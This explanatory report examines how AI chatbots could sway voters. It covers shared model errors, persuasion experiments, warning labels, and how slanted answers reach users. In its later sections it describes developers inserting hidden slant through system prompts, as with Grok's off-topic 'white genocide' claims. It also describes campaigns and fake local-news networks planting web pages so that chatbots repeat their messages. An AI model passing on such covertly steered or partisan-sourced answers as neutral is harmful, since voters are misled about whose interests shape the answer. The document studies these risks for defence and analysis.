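Models also share errors when they predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models to forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Some overlap is unavoidable because an event that surprises one forecaster usually surprises others, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The study found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on a forecasting site, though it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

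None of these tests used election questions, and many used questions chosen for their difficulty. But the election audits suggest the same pattern. Rival chatbots agreed on well-known facts, and five of six gave an outdated deadline for correcting a ballot signature in Arizona. The likely reasons for shared errors also apply to politics. The Argument points out that the leading companies train their models on much of the same text and that their researchers move between companies.

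### What a second chatbot adds to a selective answer

When everything a chatbot says is true, the voter needs a second chatbot to supply what the first one left out. In the earlier example, a slanted chatbot reported all four facts in favour of a rent cap but only one of the six against, so a voter who trusted it thought that 80% of the evidence supported the cap. The table shows what happens if the voter asks another chatbot and combines the two lists, counting each fact once.

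| Second chatbot | Combined list | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same slant, same five facts | 4 for, 1 against | 80% |
| Same slant, but a different drawback | 4 for, 2 against | 67% |
| Balanced, five facts at random | 4 for, usually 3 or 4 against | 50–57% |
| Balanced, all ten facts | 4 for, 6 against | 40% |
| Opposite slant, all six drawbacks and one benefit | 4 for, 6 against | 40% |

A short balanced answer removes only part of the slant, because it repeats some facts the reader already has and misses others. An openly opposed chatbot does better, because its developer has a reason to make it report every drawback. When chatbots leave facts out, rival developers with opposing aims can therefore protect voters better than rivals who agree. This works only if the opposed chatbots have access to all the facts and answer truthfully, and if the voter asks both.

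A second source also limits a sender who persuades a voter under a known rule. In the earlier example, a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy is good and will vote yes if that chance rises to at least 50%. Of 300 such policies, 90 are good. A sender who is the voter's only source can get the voter to vote yes on 180 of them, including 90 bad ones.

Now give the voter a second chatbot that has no stake in the result. If it always reveals the truth, the voter says yes to the 90 good policies and no others, and the sender's advantage is gone. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the sender's reports. The sender can no longer rely on leaving the voter at exactly 50%, because a negative second answer would then bring a no. The sender's best rule is now to divide the policies in this way:

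- The sender calls 50 policies "favourable", of which 40 are good. The voter is then 80% sure, which is just enough for a yes even if the second chatbot disagrees.
- The sender calls the other 250 "unfavourable", of which 50 are good. The voter says yes only when the second chatbot calls the policy good, which happens for 40 of the good policies and 40 of the bad ones.

The sender now gets a yes vote 130 times out of 300, down from 180. That is still slightly more than the 114 yes votes the second chatbot alone would have produced. The voter makes 60 mistakes, down from 90, but would have made the same number by listening only to the second chatbot.

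If the second chatbot repeats the sender's reports, the sender still wins 180 times. A voter who knew that the reports had the same origin would ignore the repetition, but one who mistook it for independent confirmation would be more confident in a bad policy than before.

### How shared information can mislead an electorate

When voters make different mistakes, the mistakes can cancel out in a majority vote. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right about which policy is better, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If all of them follow one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

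This can happen even if only a small share of voters follow the chatbot. In an electorate of a million, suppose a tenth follow it and 55% of the rest are right. When the chatbot is wrong, correct votes are only 49.5% of the total, so the wrong side wins. When it is right, the right side wins easily. The result therefore depends on whether the chatbot is right, and several chatbots with the same errors would have the same effect as one. These figures exaggerate the danger, because real voters already share newspapers and friends, and few copy a chatbot's answer outright.

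Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, show that a sender may be able to mislead an electorate even when voters have plenty of independent evidence between them. Their model is easier to follow with a rent cap as the example:

- Voters decide by majority whether to introduce the cap, which either works or fails.
- Some people always vote for the cap and some always vote against it, but neither group is a majority.
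- Everyone else wants the cap only if it works, though they differ in how sure they need to be.
- Each voter has some weak evidence of their own, independent of other people's.
- Voters choose as if their own vote will decide the result, since it makes no difference otherwise.

Without interference, a large electorate in this model almost always chooses what the majority would want if everyone knew the truth. A sender who knows whether the cap works then sends voters additional messages. Neither a public announcement nor private messages that the sender draws independently for each voter can change the result of a large election. The voters' own evidence still leads the majority to the right choice.

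Private messages that are linked to one another can change it. In nearly every election, the sender tells all voters the truth. In a few, the sender tells almost everyone "unclear" and tells a handful the opposite of the truth. Voters know the sender works this way, but each sees only their own message.

A voter who gets the message "the cap works" can change the result only if the other votes are tied. A tie suggests that most people got "unclear", because if everyone had received the same clear message, most would have voted the same way. When most people get "unclear", the few clear messages are false, so the voter should vote as if the cap fails.

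Everyone else with a clear message reasons the same way. In the usual case, almost everyone has received the truth and, apart from the committed supporters of the right policy, votes against that policy, so the wrong one wins by a wide margin. This outcome is consistent with the voters' reasoning, because true messages do lead to lopsided results and a tie does point to the rare case.

In a large enough electorate, this scheme produces the wrong result almost every time. Similar schemes let the sender obtain any result, whatever the truth. The sender does not need to know the voters' preferences or evidence, and needs almost no ability to commit to the scheme in advance. In one example, a sender has a 93% chance of getting a group of just 11 voters to pass a chosen policy. In another, with 199 voters, manipulation almost always succeeds even though 40% of them vote on their evidence alone,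 without considering ties.

Manipulation is possible in this model but not certain. The wrong policy can win in an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no one can do better by changing only their own vote. The same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the right policy wins, and the theory does not show which one voters would settle on. Heese and Lauermann argue that the manipulated equilibrium is plausible because people with clear messages would keep voting the same way even if others voted slightly differently.

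Real voters probably don't reason about ties this way. If they all believed the messages in this scheme, they would choose correctly, because the messages are nearly always true. A developer is therefore unlikely to swing a real election like this. But the scheme shows that even accurate messages and independent evidence don't guarantee that the majority gets what it wants.

Chatbots do fit one part of the model unusually well, because a developer can send private messages to millions of people and link those messages through a single system prompt. Heese and Lauermann suggest that someone manipulating the media might do best by creating doubt about the quality of the news and about how others see it, rather than by slanting all of it in one direction.

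### When one true public statement is enough

In Heese and Lauermann's model, an answer that every voter saw would be harmless. That protection can fail when voters want different things. Heese and Lauermann contrast their model with an earlier one by Alonso and Câmara (2016), in which the sender knows what each voter wants and voters have no private evidence. The earlier model also assumes that people vote for the policy they prefer even when their vote can't change the result. In that model, the sender can build different winning majorities using only public statements.

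For example, suppose a city has three equally large districts, North, Centre and South. A rent cap would help exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one. Residents will vote for the cap only if it has at least a 50% chance of helping their own district. With no further information, that chance is one in three, so everyone votes no.

The sender knows which district would benefit and truthfully names one of the two that would not, chosen at random. If the sender names North, residents of Centre and South each see a 50% chance of benefiting, so both districts vote yes and the cap passes by two to one. The cap passes in the same way whichever district the sender names. If everyone knew which district would benefit, the other two would vote no and the cap would always fail.

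If every chatbot repeated the sender's statement word for word, an audit would find them all accurate and in full agreement. Voters would all have the same information, but the result would be the opposite of the one they would choose with the full facts. A single chatbot could prevent this by naming the district that would benefit, if enough voters saw its answer.

### What comparing chatbots can reveal

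Comparing chatbots' answers works best when one chatbot gets a checkable fact wrong and its rivals get it right, or when only one developer slants its answers. Someone still has to make the comparison, and can easily miss a slant aimed at particular users.

Comparing chatbots cannot reveal that all of them omit a fact or cover a drawback in only half a sentence. Detecting this requires an independent list of the relevant facts, which few policy questions have.

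When chatbots give voting advice, their agreement may itself be the problem. In the Dutch data protection authority's test, the chatbots recommended the same two parties far too often. A voter who compared recommendations from two chatbots could easily have mistaken their shared bias for confirmation that the advice was sound.

False information from outside can also reach several chatbots at once. The fabricated midterm polls did not require any developer's cooperation, because chatbots that search the web can find the same pages. To check whether two matching answers are independent, voters can start by comparing their links. If both answers link to the same page, or to pages that copied it, the voter has only one source.

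## Which voters are moved, and what trust and warnings change

Most voters judge a chatbot's answer by what they already know, their existing views and any doubts they have about the chatbot, and few will compare its links with another chatbot's before believing it. In the trials so far, doubting a persuasive chatbot's motives has protected people more than following politics closely, which has given little measurable protection. A short warning can create such doubts, but the doubts may also lead people to reject correct answers.

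### Receiving a message and accepting it

The best-known theory of who changes their mind about politics comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's mind only if they receive it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. People with more political awareness, meaning those who follow politics more closely, receive more messages. They also reject more of them, because they are better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values.

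Suppose a party campaigns for a rent cap among voters whose values make them inclined to oppose it. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the model works.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of a changed mind | The same chance if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
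| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.15 |

In an ordinary campaign, voters with moderate political awareness change their views most. The least aware would be easy to persuade but rarely hear the argument, while the most aware hear it and reject it.

A voter who starts a conversation with a chatbot about the cap is almost certain to receive the argument. The last column shows that the least aware voters then become the easiest to move, about five times as likely to change their minds as the most aware. Some of the least aware may not follow a long reply full of statistics, but with these numbers, they would still change more than the middle group if at least 63% of them understood the argument.

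A chatbot may also weaken the second step. In Zaller's model, aware people resist a message because they can tell that it conflicts with their values, often from cues such as the speaker's party. A chatbot's answer carries no party label. A well-informed conservative who would dismiss a Democratic leaflet on rent caps might accept the same facts from ChatGPT. If so, the 0.15 in the table would rise, and the gap between informed and uninformed voters would shrink.

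The model has had mixed results. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third, as the model predicts. But among voters who had received the parties' messages, the more aware were no more likely to form an opinion that matched their values. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended the core of the model but conceded that his original book had understated how many opinions political leaders cannot easily shape.

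### Whether knowledge protects people

In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead in persuasion was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This seems at first to confirm that less informed people are easier to persuade. Of the 14 characteristics tested, only knowledge and starting attitude clearly changed the size of the lead.

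However, the AI's total effect is its lead over human persuaders plus the effect those humans had. If, for example, the humans moved less informed people by 6 points and better informed people by 9, the AI would have moved them by 13.0 and 14.4 points. The better informed would then have changed more, even though the AI's lead was smaller among them. The lead shows only that replacing a human persuader with an AI makes more difference when the listener knows less.

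Lin and colleagues included a control group in their study of the Massachusetts ballot measure, but they did not test what voters knew. Before the Canadian and Polish elections, they recorded voters' interest and involvement in politics, which are related to knowledge but distinct from it.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, which found that how much people moved did not clearly differ with their interest in politics, news consumption or familiarity with AI. The researchers had expected people who followed politics less closely to move more, as earlier research on campaigns and the media had suggested.

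Their result does not prove that these groups moved equally. When researchers split a sample in half and compare the effects in each half, the uncertainty about the difference is about twice the uncertainty about the overall effect. A trial that can reliably detect an average effect of 5 points can therefore reliably detect a difference between the halves only if it is at least about 10 points. The least informed voters could be somewhat easier to move without the trial detecting it.

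The evidence counts against the idea that only uninformed voters are at risk. It doesn't support the model's prediction of a fivefold gap, perhaps because chatbots give informed people few of the cues that usually put them on guard. General political knowledge may also not help much with a particular issue, since someone who can name every cabinet minister may never have read a study of rent control.

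### Opponents, supporters and party

Persuasion depends more clearly on a person's starting attitude than on their knowledge. In the large UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

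Opponents of a policy move more than supporters partly because they have more room to move on the rating scale. Someone who rates a rent cap at 10 out of 100 can move up by 90 points, while someone at 80 can move up by only 20. A large effect on opponents therefore does not mean that they were more open-minded than supporters.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, strong opponents and strong supporters either talked to a chatbot that argued against their view or were in a control group. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that argued for or against legalisation.

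| Starting view | People | Comparison | Difference in support, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | "Yes" chatbot and control group | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| In between | 193 | "Yes" chatbot and "no" chatbot | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | "No" chatbot and control group | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

The middle figure again combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each one moved people by about 11 points if they were equally effective. Even people with strong views shifted, although strong supporters shifted less than strong opponents. The groups were small, and one ballot measure isn't enough to tell whether supporters are generally firmer or the case for legalisation was easier to make.

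A chatbot that promotes a candidate can win votes among both the candidate's supporters and opponents, but in different ways. In the US election experiment, the conversations mainly changed how people felt about the candidate they opposed and made supporters of the chatbot's candidate more likely to say they would vote. Together, these effects raised the share who intended to vote for the chatbot's candidate by similar amounts in both groups. The chatbots did not noticeably discourage people who opposed their candidate from voting. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 0.2 points higher than before, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.2.

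Party loyalty may also protect people from persuasion, since Aldahoul and colleagues' participants moved less when a chatbot argued against their own party. This can be consistent with the finding that opponents move most, because people don't always agree with their party's policies. A Democrat who already doubts a Democratic policy may have plenty of room to move in either direction, but loyalty to the party can still hold them back.

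### When people trust a chatbot

Trust in AI may matter more than political interest. Lin and colleagues searched the characteristics of voters in their Canadian experiment for those that best predicted the size of the effect. Trust in AI was the best predictor, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland the best predictor was age, with smaller effects on older people. Neither result is firm, because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the results differed between the two countries.

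The Canadian pattern also does not show that trust causes persuasion, because people who trust AI may hold weaker political views or be more willing to read long replies. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change people's trust at random and see whether persuasion changes too.

In earlier studies reviewed by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, people resisted relying on a machine's judgement in matters that seemed subjective, moral or tied to their identity. They were more accepting in technical matters, where they valued objectivity. For example, "Should I support a rent cap?" sounds like a question of values, while "What happens to rents under a cap?" sounds technical. People would probably be less wary of a slanted answer to the technical question, although it could affect their vote just as much.

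Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also ran an experiment on how people judge political outreach by AI. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table shows how each feature changed people's ratings on seven-point scales.

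| Rating | AI rather than human, US | AI rather than human, UK | Persuading rather than informing, US | Persuading rather than informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
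| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 (unclear) | −0.03 (unclear) | −0.18 (unclear) | −0.23 |

People disliked both the intention to persuade and the use of AI, but for somewhat different reasons. The intention to persuade mainly made them feel that the outreach threatened their freedom to make up their own minds, while the use of AI did more to make it seem inappropriate. When an AI set out to persuade, the two negative effects roughly added up in the United States, but in the United Kingdom the combination was less damaging than their sum on several ratings. The researchers had expected the combination to provoke an especially strong reaction.

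In the last row, which matters most for protecting voters, using AI made no clear difference to people's willingness to take part. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations responded somewhat more favourably to an AI than to a human when asked if they would take part. Disapproval may therefore reduce goodwill towards a campaign without stopping voters from taking part.

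People also gave these ratings for an imagined encounter with a campaign that was open about its identity and aims. When a voter asks ChatGPT about rents, no campaign has approached them, so they see nothing to disapprove of if a developer has slanted the answer.

Knowing that a message comes from AI seems to offer little protection. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing how AI works may help a little. In experiments where Fisher and colleagues gave people slanted chatbots, participants who knew more about AI changed their opinions less in some comparisons, but not clearly in others.

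### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison ran an experiment that randomly varied people's trust. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could, without inventing evidence.

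Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- an even-handed notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced
- a message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party
- the same message with details of the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party

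All the details about Altman were true. Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump, while Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 among those who saw the message about training data, and by 0.86 among those who saw the message with the photograph. The photograph message cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief fell from 34% to 22%. The even-handed notice made almost no difference.

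People who saw the stronger message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more with the chatbot than the others did. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message led people to defend their own side against an apparent opponent. The message worked about equally well regardless of how much people had trusted AI beforehand or thought they knew about the topic. This result fits Zaller's model, in which people resist an argument once they have a cue that it comes from the other side.

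Such a cue can work even if it is unfair. The chatbot gave everyone the same kind of answer, and only their beliefs about its politics differed. A politician whose claims chatbots keep correcting therefore has a reason to tell supporters that the chatbots are biased, whether they are or not. Republicans had heard many complaints about "woke AI" before the experiment, and in the group with the blank screen they were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their party.

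The researchers did not test the effect of telling participants that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party. That might have made people less wary. If so, a chatbot that seemed to share a voter's politics would be the most able to mislead them.

### A short warning about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that mentions no party. They told people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue.

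The researchers ran two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. In each, participants gave their views, either saw the warning or didn't, exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot and gave their views again. The chatbot argued against the participant's starting position. If that position was near the middle of the scale, the software randomly chose which side the chatbot would argue.

In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged five measures: four attitudes to new building and zoning reform, and a choice between giving $100 to a group that campaigns against gentrification and to one that promotes denser housing. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence on this average by 1.8 points out of 100 (interval 0.7 to 2.9).

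In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a specific one that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Both estimates were imprecise, and the interval for the general warning just included zero.

Combining the studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. They calculated each reduction as a share of the change among people who saw no warning, so if unwarned people moved 6 points on a topic and warned people moved 3, the reduction would be 50%.

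"About half" is a rough figure. Unwarned people moved by an average of 8.4 points across the topics, and the combined reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of that. The averages weight the topics differently, so they need not agree, but the gap shows that the percentage depends on how the researchers combine the results.

The warning may, however, have been more effective than it appears. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the chatbots usually argued against people's starting positions, this tendency probably caused some of the change in the unwarned group, and no warning could prevent that part. If it caused 2 points of a 6-point change, only 4 points were persuasion, and a warning that removed 3 points would have stopped three quarters of the persuasion rather than half.

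The warning did not clearly reduce trust in AI as a whole. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, but the interval ran from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger message did slightly reduce people's general trust in chatbots and their willingness to have such a conversation again.

Revealing the chatbot's side added no clear benefit. This is surprising, because a reader who knows a source's bias can draw better conclusions from what it leaves out. But the chatbots in these studies argued so openly against people's views that warned participants could probably tell which side they were on. Disclosure might help more with a chatbot that leaned slightly while appearing to inform, because its bias would be harder to detect.

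### Whether warnings make people doubt accurate answers

A good warning would make people more resistant to slanted answers without making them less receptive to fair ones. Orchinik and Rand tested only the first effect and leave the effect on accurate or helpful answers to future work. All their chatbots tried to persuade people on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. The small change in general trust is encouraging, but people can say they trust AI as much as before and still discount a particular answer.

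DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show that people who suspect a chatbot of bias may reject good information along with bad. Their chatbot was correcting beliefs that most economists consider wrong, and people who had read about its supposed bias held on to those beliefs more often. The chatbot's replies differed somewhat from ordinary accurate answers, because the researchers had told it to choose the most persuasive arguments.

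The two general notices also had different effects. DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice did not weaken a truthful correction, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning considerably weakened one-sided persuasion. Warned people may be able to tell truthful corrections from one-sided persuasion, or the wording may have mattered. The even-handed notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix, while the other warned that the chatbot might be trying to manipulate the reader. The studies also used different topics and chatbots, so comparing them can't settle the question.

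Research on other kinds of warning suggests that they may not help people judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people that taught participants to recognise emotional manipulation. Participants got better at spotting it but no better at telling true from false, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used articles and posts rather than conversations.

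A warning about slanted chatbot answers could do more harm than good if it makes accurate answers even slightly less persuasive. Suppose that 95 of every 100 political conversations are accurate and move people's beliefs 10 points towards the truth, while the other five are slanted and move them 10 points away. The total gain is 950 points minus 50, or 900. A warning that halves only the effect of the slanted conversations raises the gain to 925. If it also weakens the accurate ones by 3%, the gain falls to 896.5, which is less than with no warning. If it halves the effect of both, the gain falls to 450.

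This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. In an election, errors that all favour one side do more damage than scattered ones, so it might be worth accepting more harm from warnings to prevent them. Warnings would also do less harm if they appeared only where slant was likely. A warning about manipulation on an accurate answer about a registration deadline, for example, would only do harm.

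A test of this trade-off would need four groups. Half the participants would get a balanced, accurate answer about a rent cap and the other half a slanted one, and half of each group would see a warning first. The warning would have made people more discerning if it reduced the influence of only the slanted answer, but merely more sceptical if it reduced the influence of both equally.

Participants in both sets of experiments saw the message once, just before a single conversation. People might soon stop reading a notice that appeared above every chat. *AI Watchdog* also describes brain-scan evidence that people tend to disregard a warning that interrupts a task, and disregard it much less when it appears at a quieter moment.

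A developer that deliberately slants its chatbot has no reason to warn users about manipulation, so voters would have to hear about the risk elsewhere, for example from schools, election officials or journalists. Orchinik and Rand gave their warning immediately before the conversation, so it is unknown whether a warning heard weeks earlier would still protect people.

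## How a tilted chatbot would reach voters in ordinary use

Warnings matter only if voters see slanted answers. The persuasion trials can't show how often that would happen, because researchers arranged every conversation. In ordinary use, anyone who wants to sway voters through a chatbot has to get a slanted message into conversations that are mostly about other things. Developers, campaigns and foreign governments might all be able to do this, but hardly anyone has measured the effect on voters. The best evidence is an eight-week field experiment in which a chatbot with a hidden instruction barely changed its users' views.

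### Changing a chatbot's instructions

Developers have the easiest access to voters, because they write the system prompt. The best-known warning came in May 2025, when Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball (Zeynep Tufekci, New York Times, cited by Velez and colleagues). The claims were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with the questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether they changed anyone's views.

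Velez and colleagues point out that a developer could more subtly have the chatbot give some sources or arguments more weight than others. Someone who asks about land reform in South Africa and gets a one-sided answer has much less reason to be suspicious than someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa.

### Writing web pages for chatbots to repeat

People outside the company can't edit the system prompt, but they can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing or changing pages that it finds when it searches the web. This is called generative engine optimisation, after the search engine optimisation that companies use to move their pages up Google's results.

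*US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes one such attempt by Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked about the primary, a chatbot had recommended Lloyd's opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd was also campaigning to help small businesses, but the chatbots had little information about that. Lloyd used a report from CampSight, a tool made by a progressive group that recruits young candidates, and published a question-and-answer page on the campaign website. The chatbot then recommended Lloyd.

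This is a single before-and-after comparison, and a chatbot can change its recommendation by chance. If the page did cause the change, it also made the chatbot better informed. Even so, a voter who wanted neutral advice might be surprised that the advice depended on a page the candidate wrote partly for chatbots.

New content can quickly reach chatbots' answers. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, found that text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes after it was published. When the company asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Alaska, all three repeated the slogan "Fish. Family. Freedom."

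The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a more ambitious plan that the firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed to write hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and produce content for YouTube and Reddit. It would then question the chatbots and revise the content until their answers reflected Minogue's platform. Fees for such work range from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) reports that Reuters did not establish that the campaign adopted the plan.

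Experts disagree about how well these methods work. Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times (republished in The Straits Times) that language models are too changeable and unpredictable for anyone to control the process easily. Haines has a tool to promote, but Lloyd's experience and the Wikipedia test suggest that a candidate can at least supply information a chatbot would otherwise lack. That probably matters most in small races, where a chatbot may find only a few pages about each candidate.

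### Sites that pose as local news

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on a network of sites that, unlike campaign websites, were not open about whose side they were on. Less than two weeks before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a competitive Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

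The Beacon was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race, and all ten belonged to a group of 37 that a security firm had identified. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in about half of NPR's test responses (19), according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Huo reported that Google's AI products did not promote the sites, so checking a second chatbot could have helped a voter in this case.

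The problem extends beyond ChatGPT and this network. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots and found that 48.2% of their 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). But NewsGuard's analysts asked about candidates and issues that the partisan sites had already covered, according to an extract from their article in SEJ's *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), so the share would probably be lower across all the election questions that voters ask.

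An answer based on such a site would be manipulative even if every story on the site were true, because few voters would accept the answer as fair if they knew that the "local newspaper" existed only to promote one candidate. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably try to get chatbots to pick up their message, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. Both tests counted citations, so they don't show how many voters saw these answers or changed their minds.

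### Foreign influence operations

There is less evidence that foreign governments have influenced voters through chatbots. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Researchers at Clemson University followed the stories through social media and into Google searches to measure how much the campaign changed what people talked about. Russian operations now attempt this more often than they try to change what people believe.

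Someone who hears such a story may ask a chatbot whether it is true. The chatbot may well refute it, as chatbots did with most familiar election falsehoods in the June audit. But the operation would still have chosen the subject, and the voter would learn nothing from the refutation about other subjects they might have asked about instead.

Planted articles are a more direct route. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. The Iranian operation planted articles that a chatbot could later find in a search, although that may not have been the purpose. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

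### Campaigns that run their own chatbots

Campaigns can also contact voters with their own chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number did this by text message during the midterms. The campaign gives the chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI", used one to make voters feel that the campaign was listening.

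Most voters ignore these messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the midterms, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if the chatbot won over one in 20 of those who replied, the campaign would gain only 85 votes.

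Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion had worked, it should have shown up in the election results. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, and less informative than the low reply rate, because the spending was on adverts and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

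### What it costs to get a voter to talk

A persuasive chatbot is of little use to a campaign if few people will talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore accounted for the cost of reaching voters as well as the effect of persuading them, following Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

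In the first of two experiments, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for immigrants and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first. Five weeks later, each increase was about 5 points. It made no clear difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human.

The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey experiment. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also priced conversations with members of Prolific, a paid survey panel. The table compares these approaches with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

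| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
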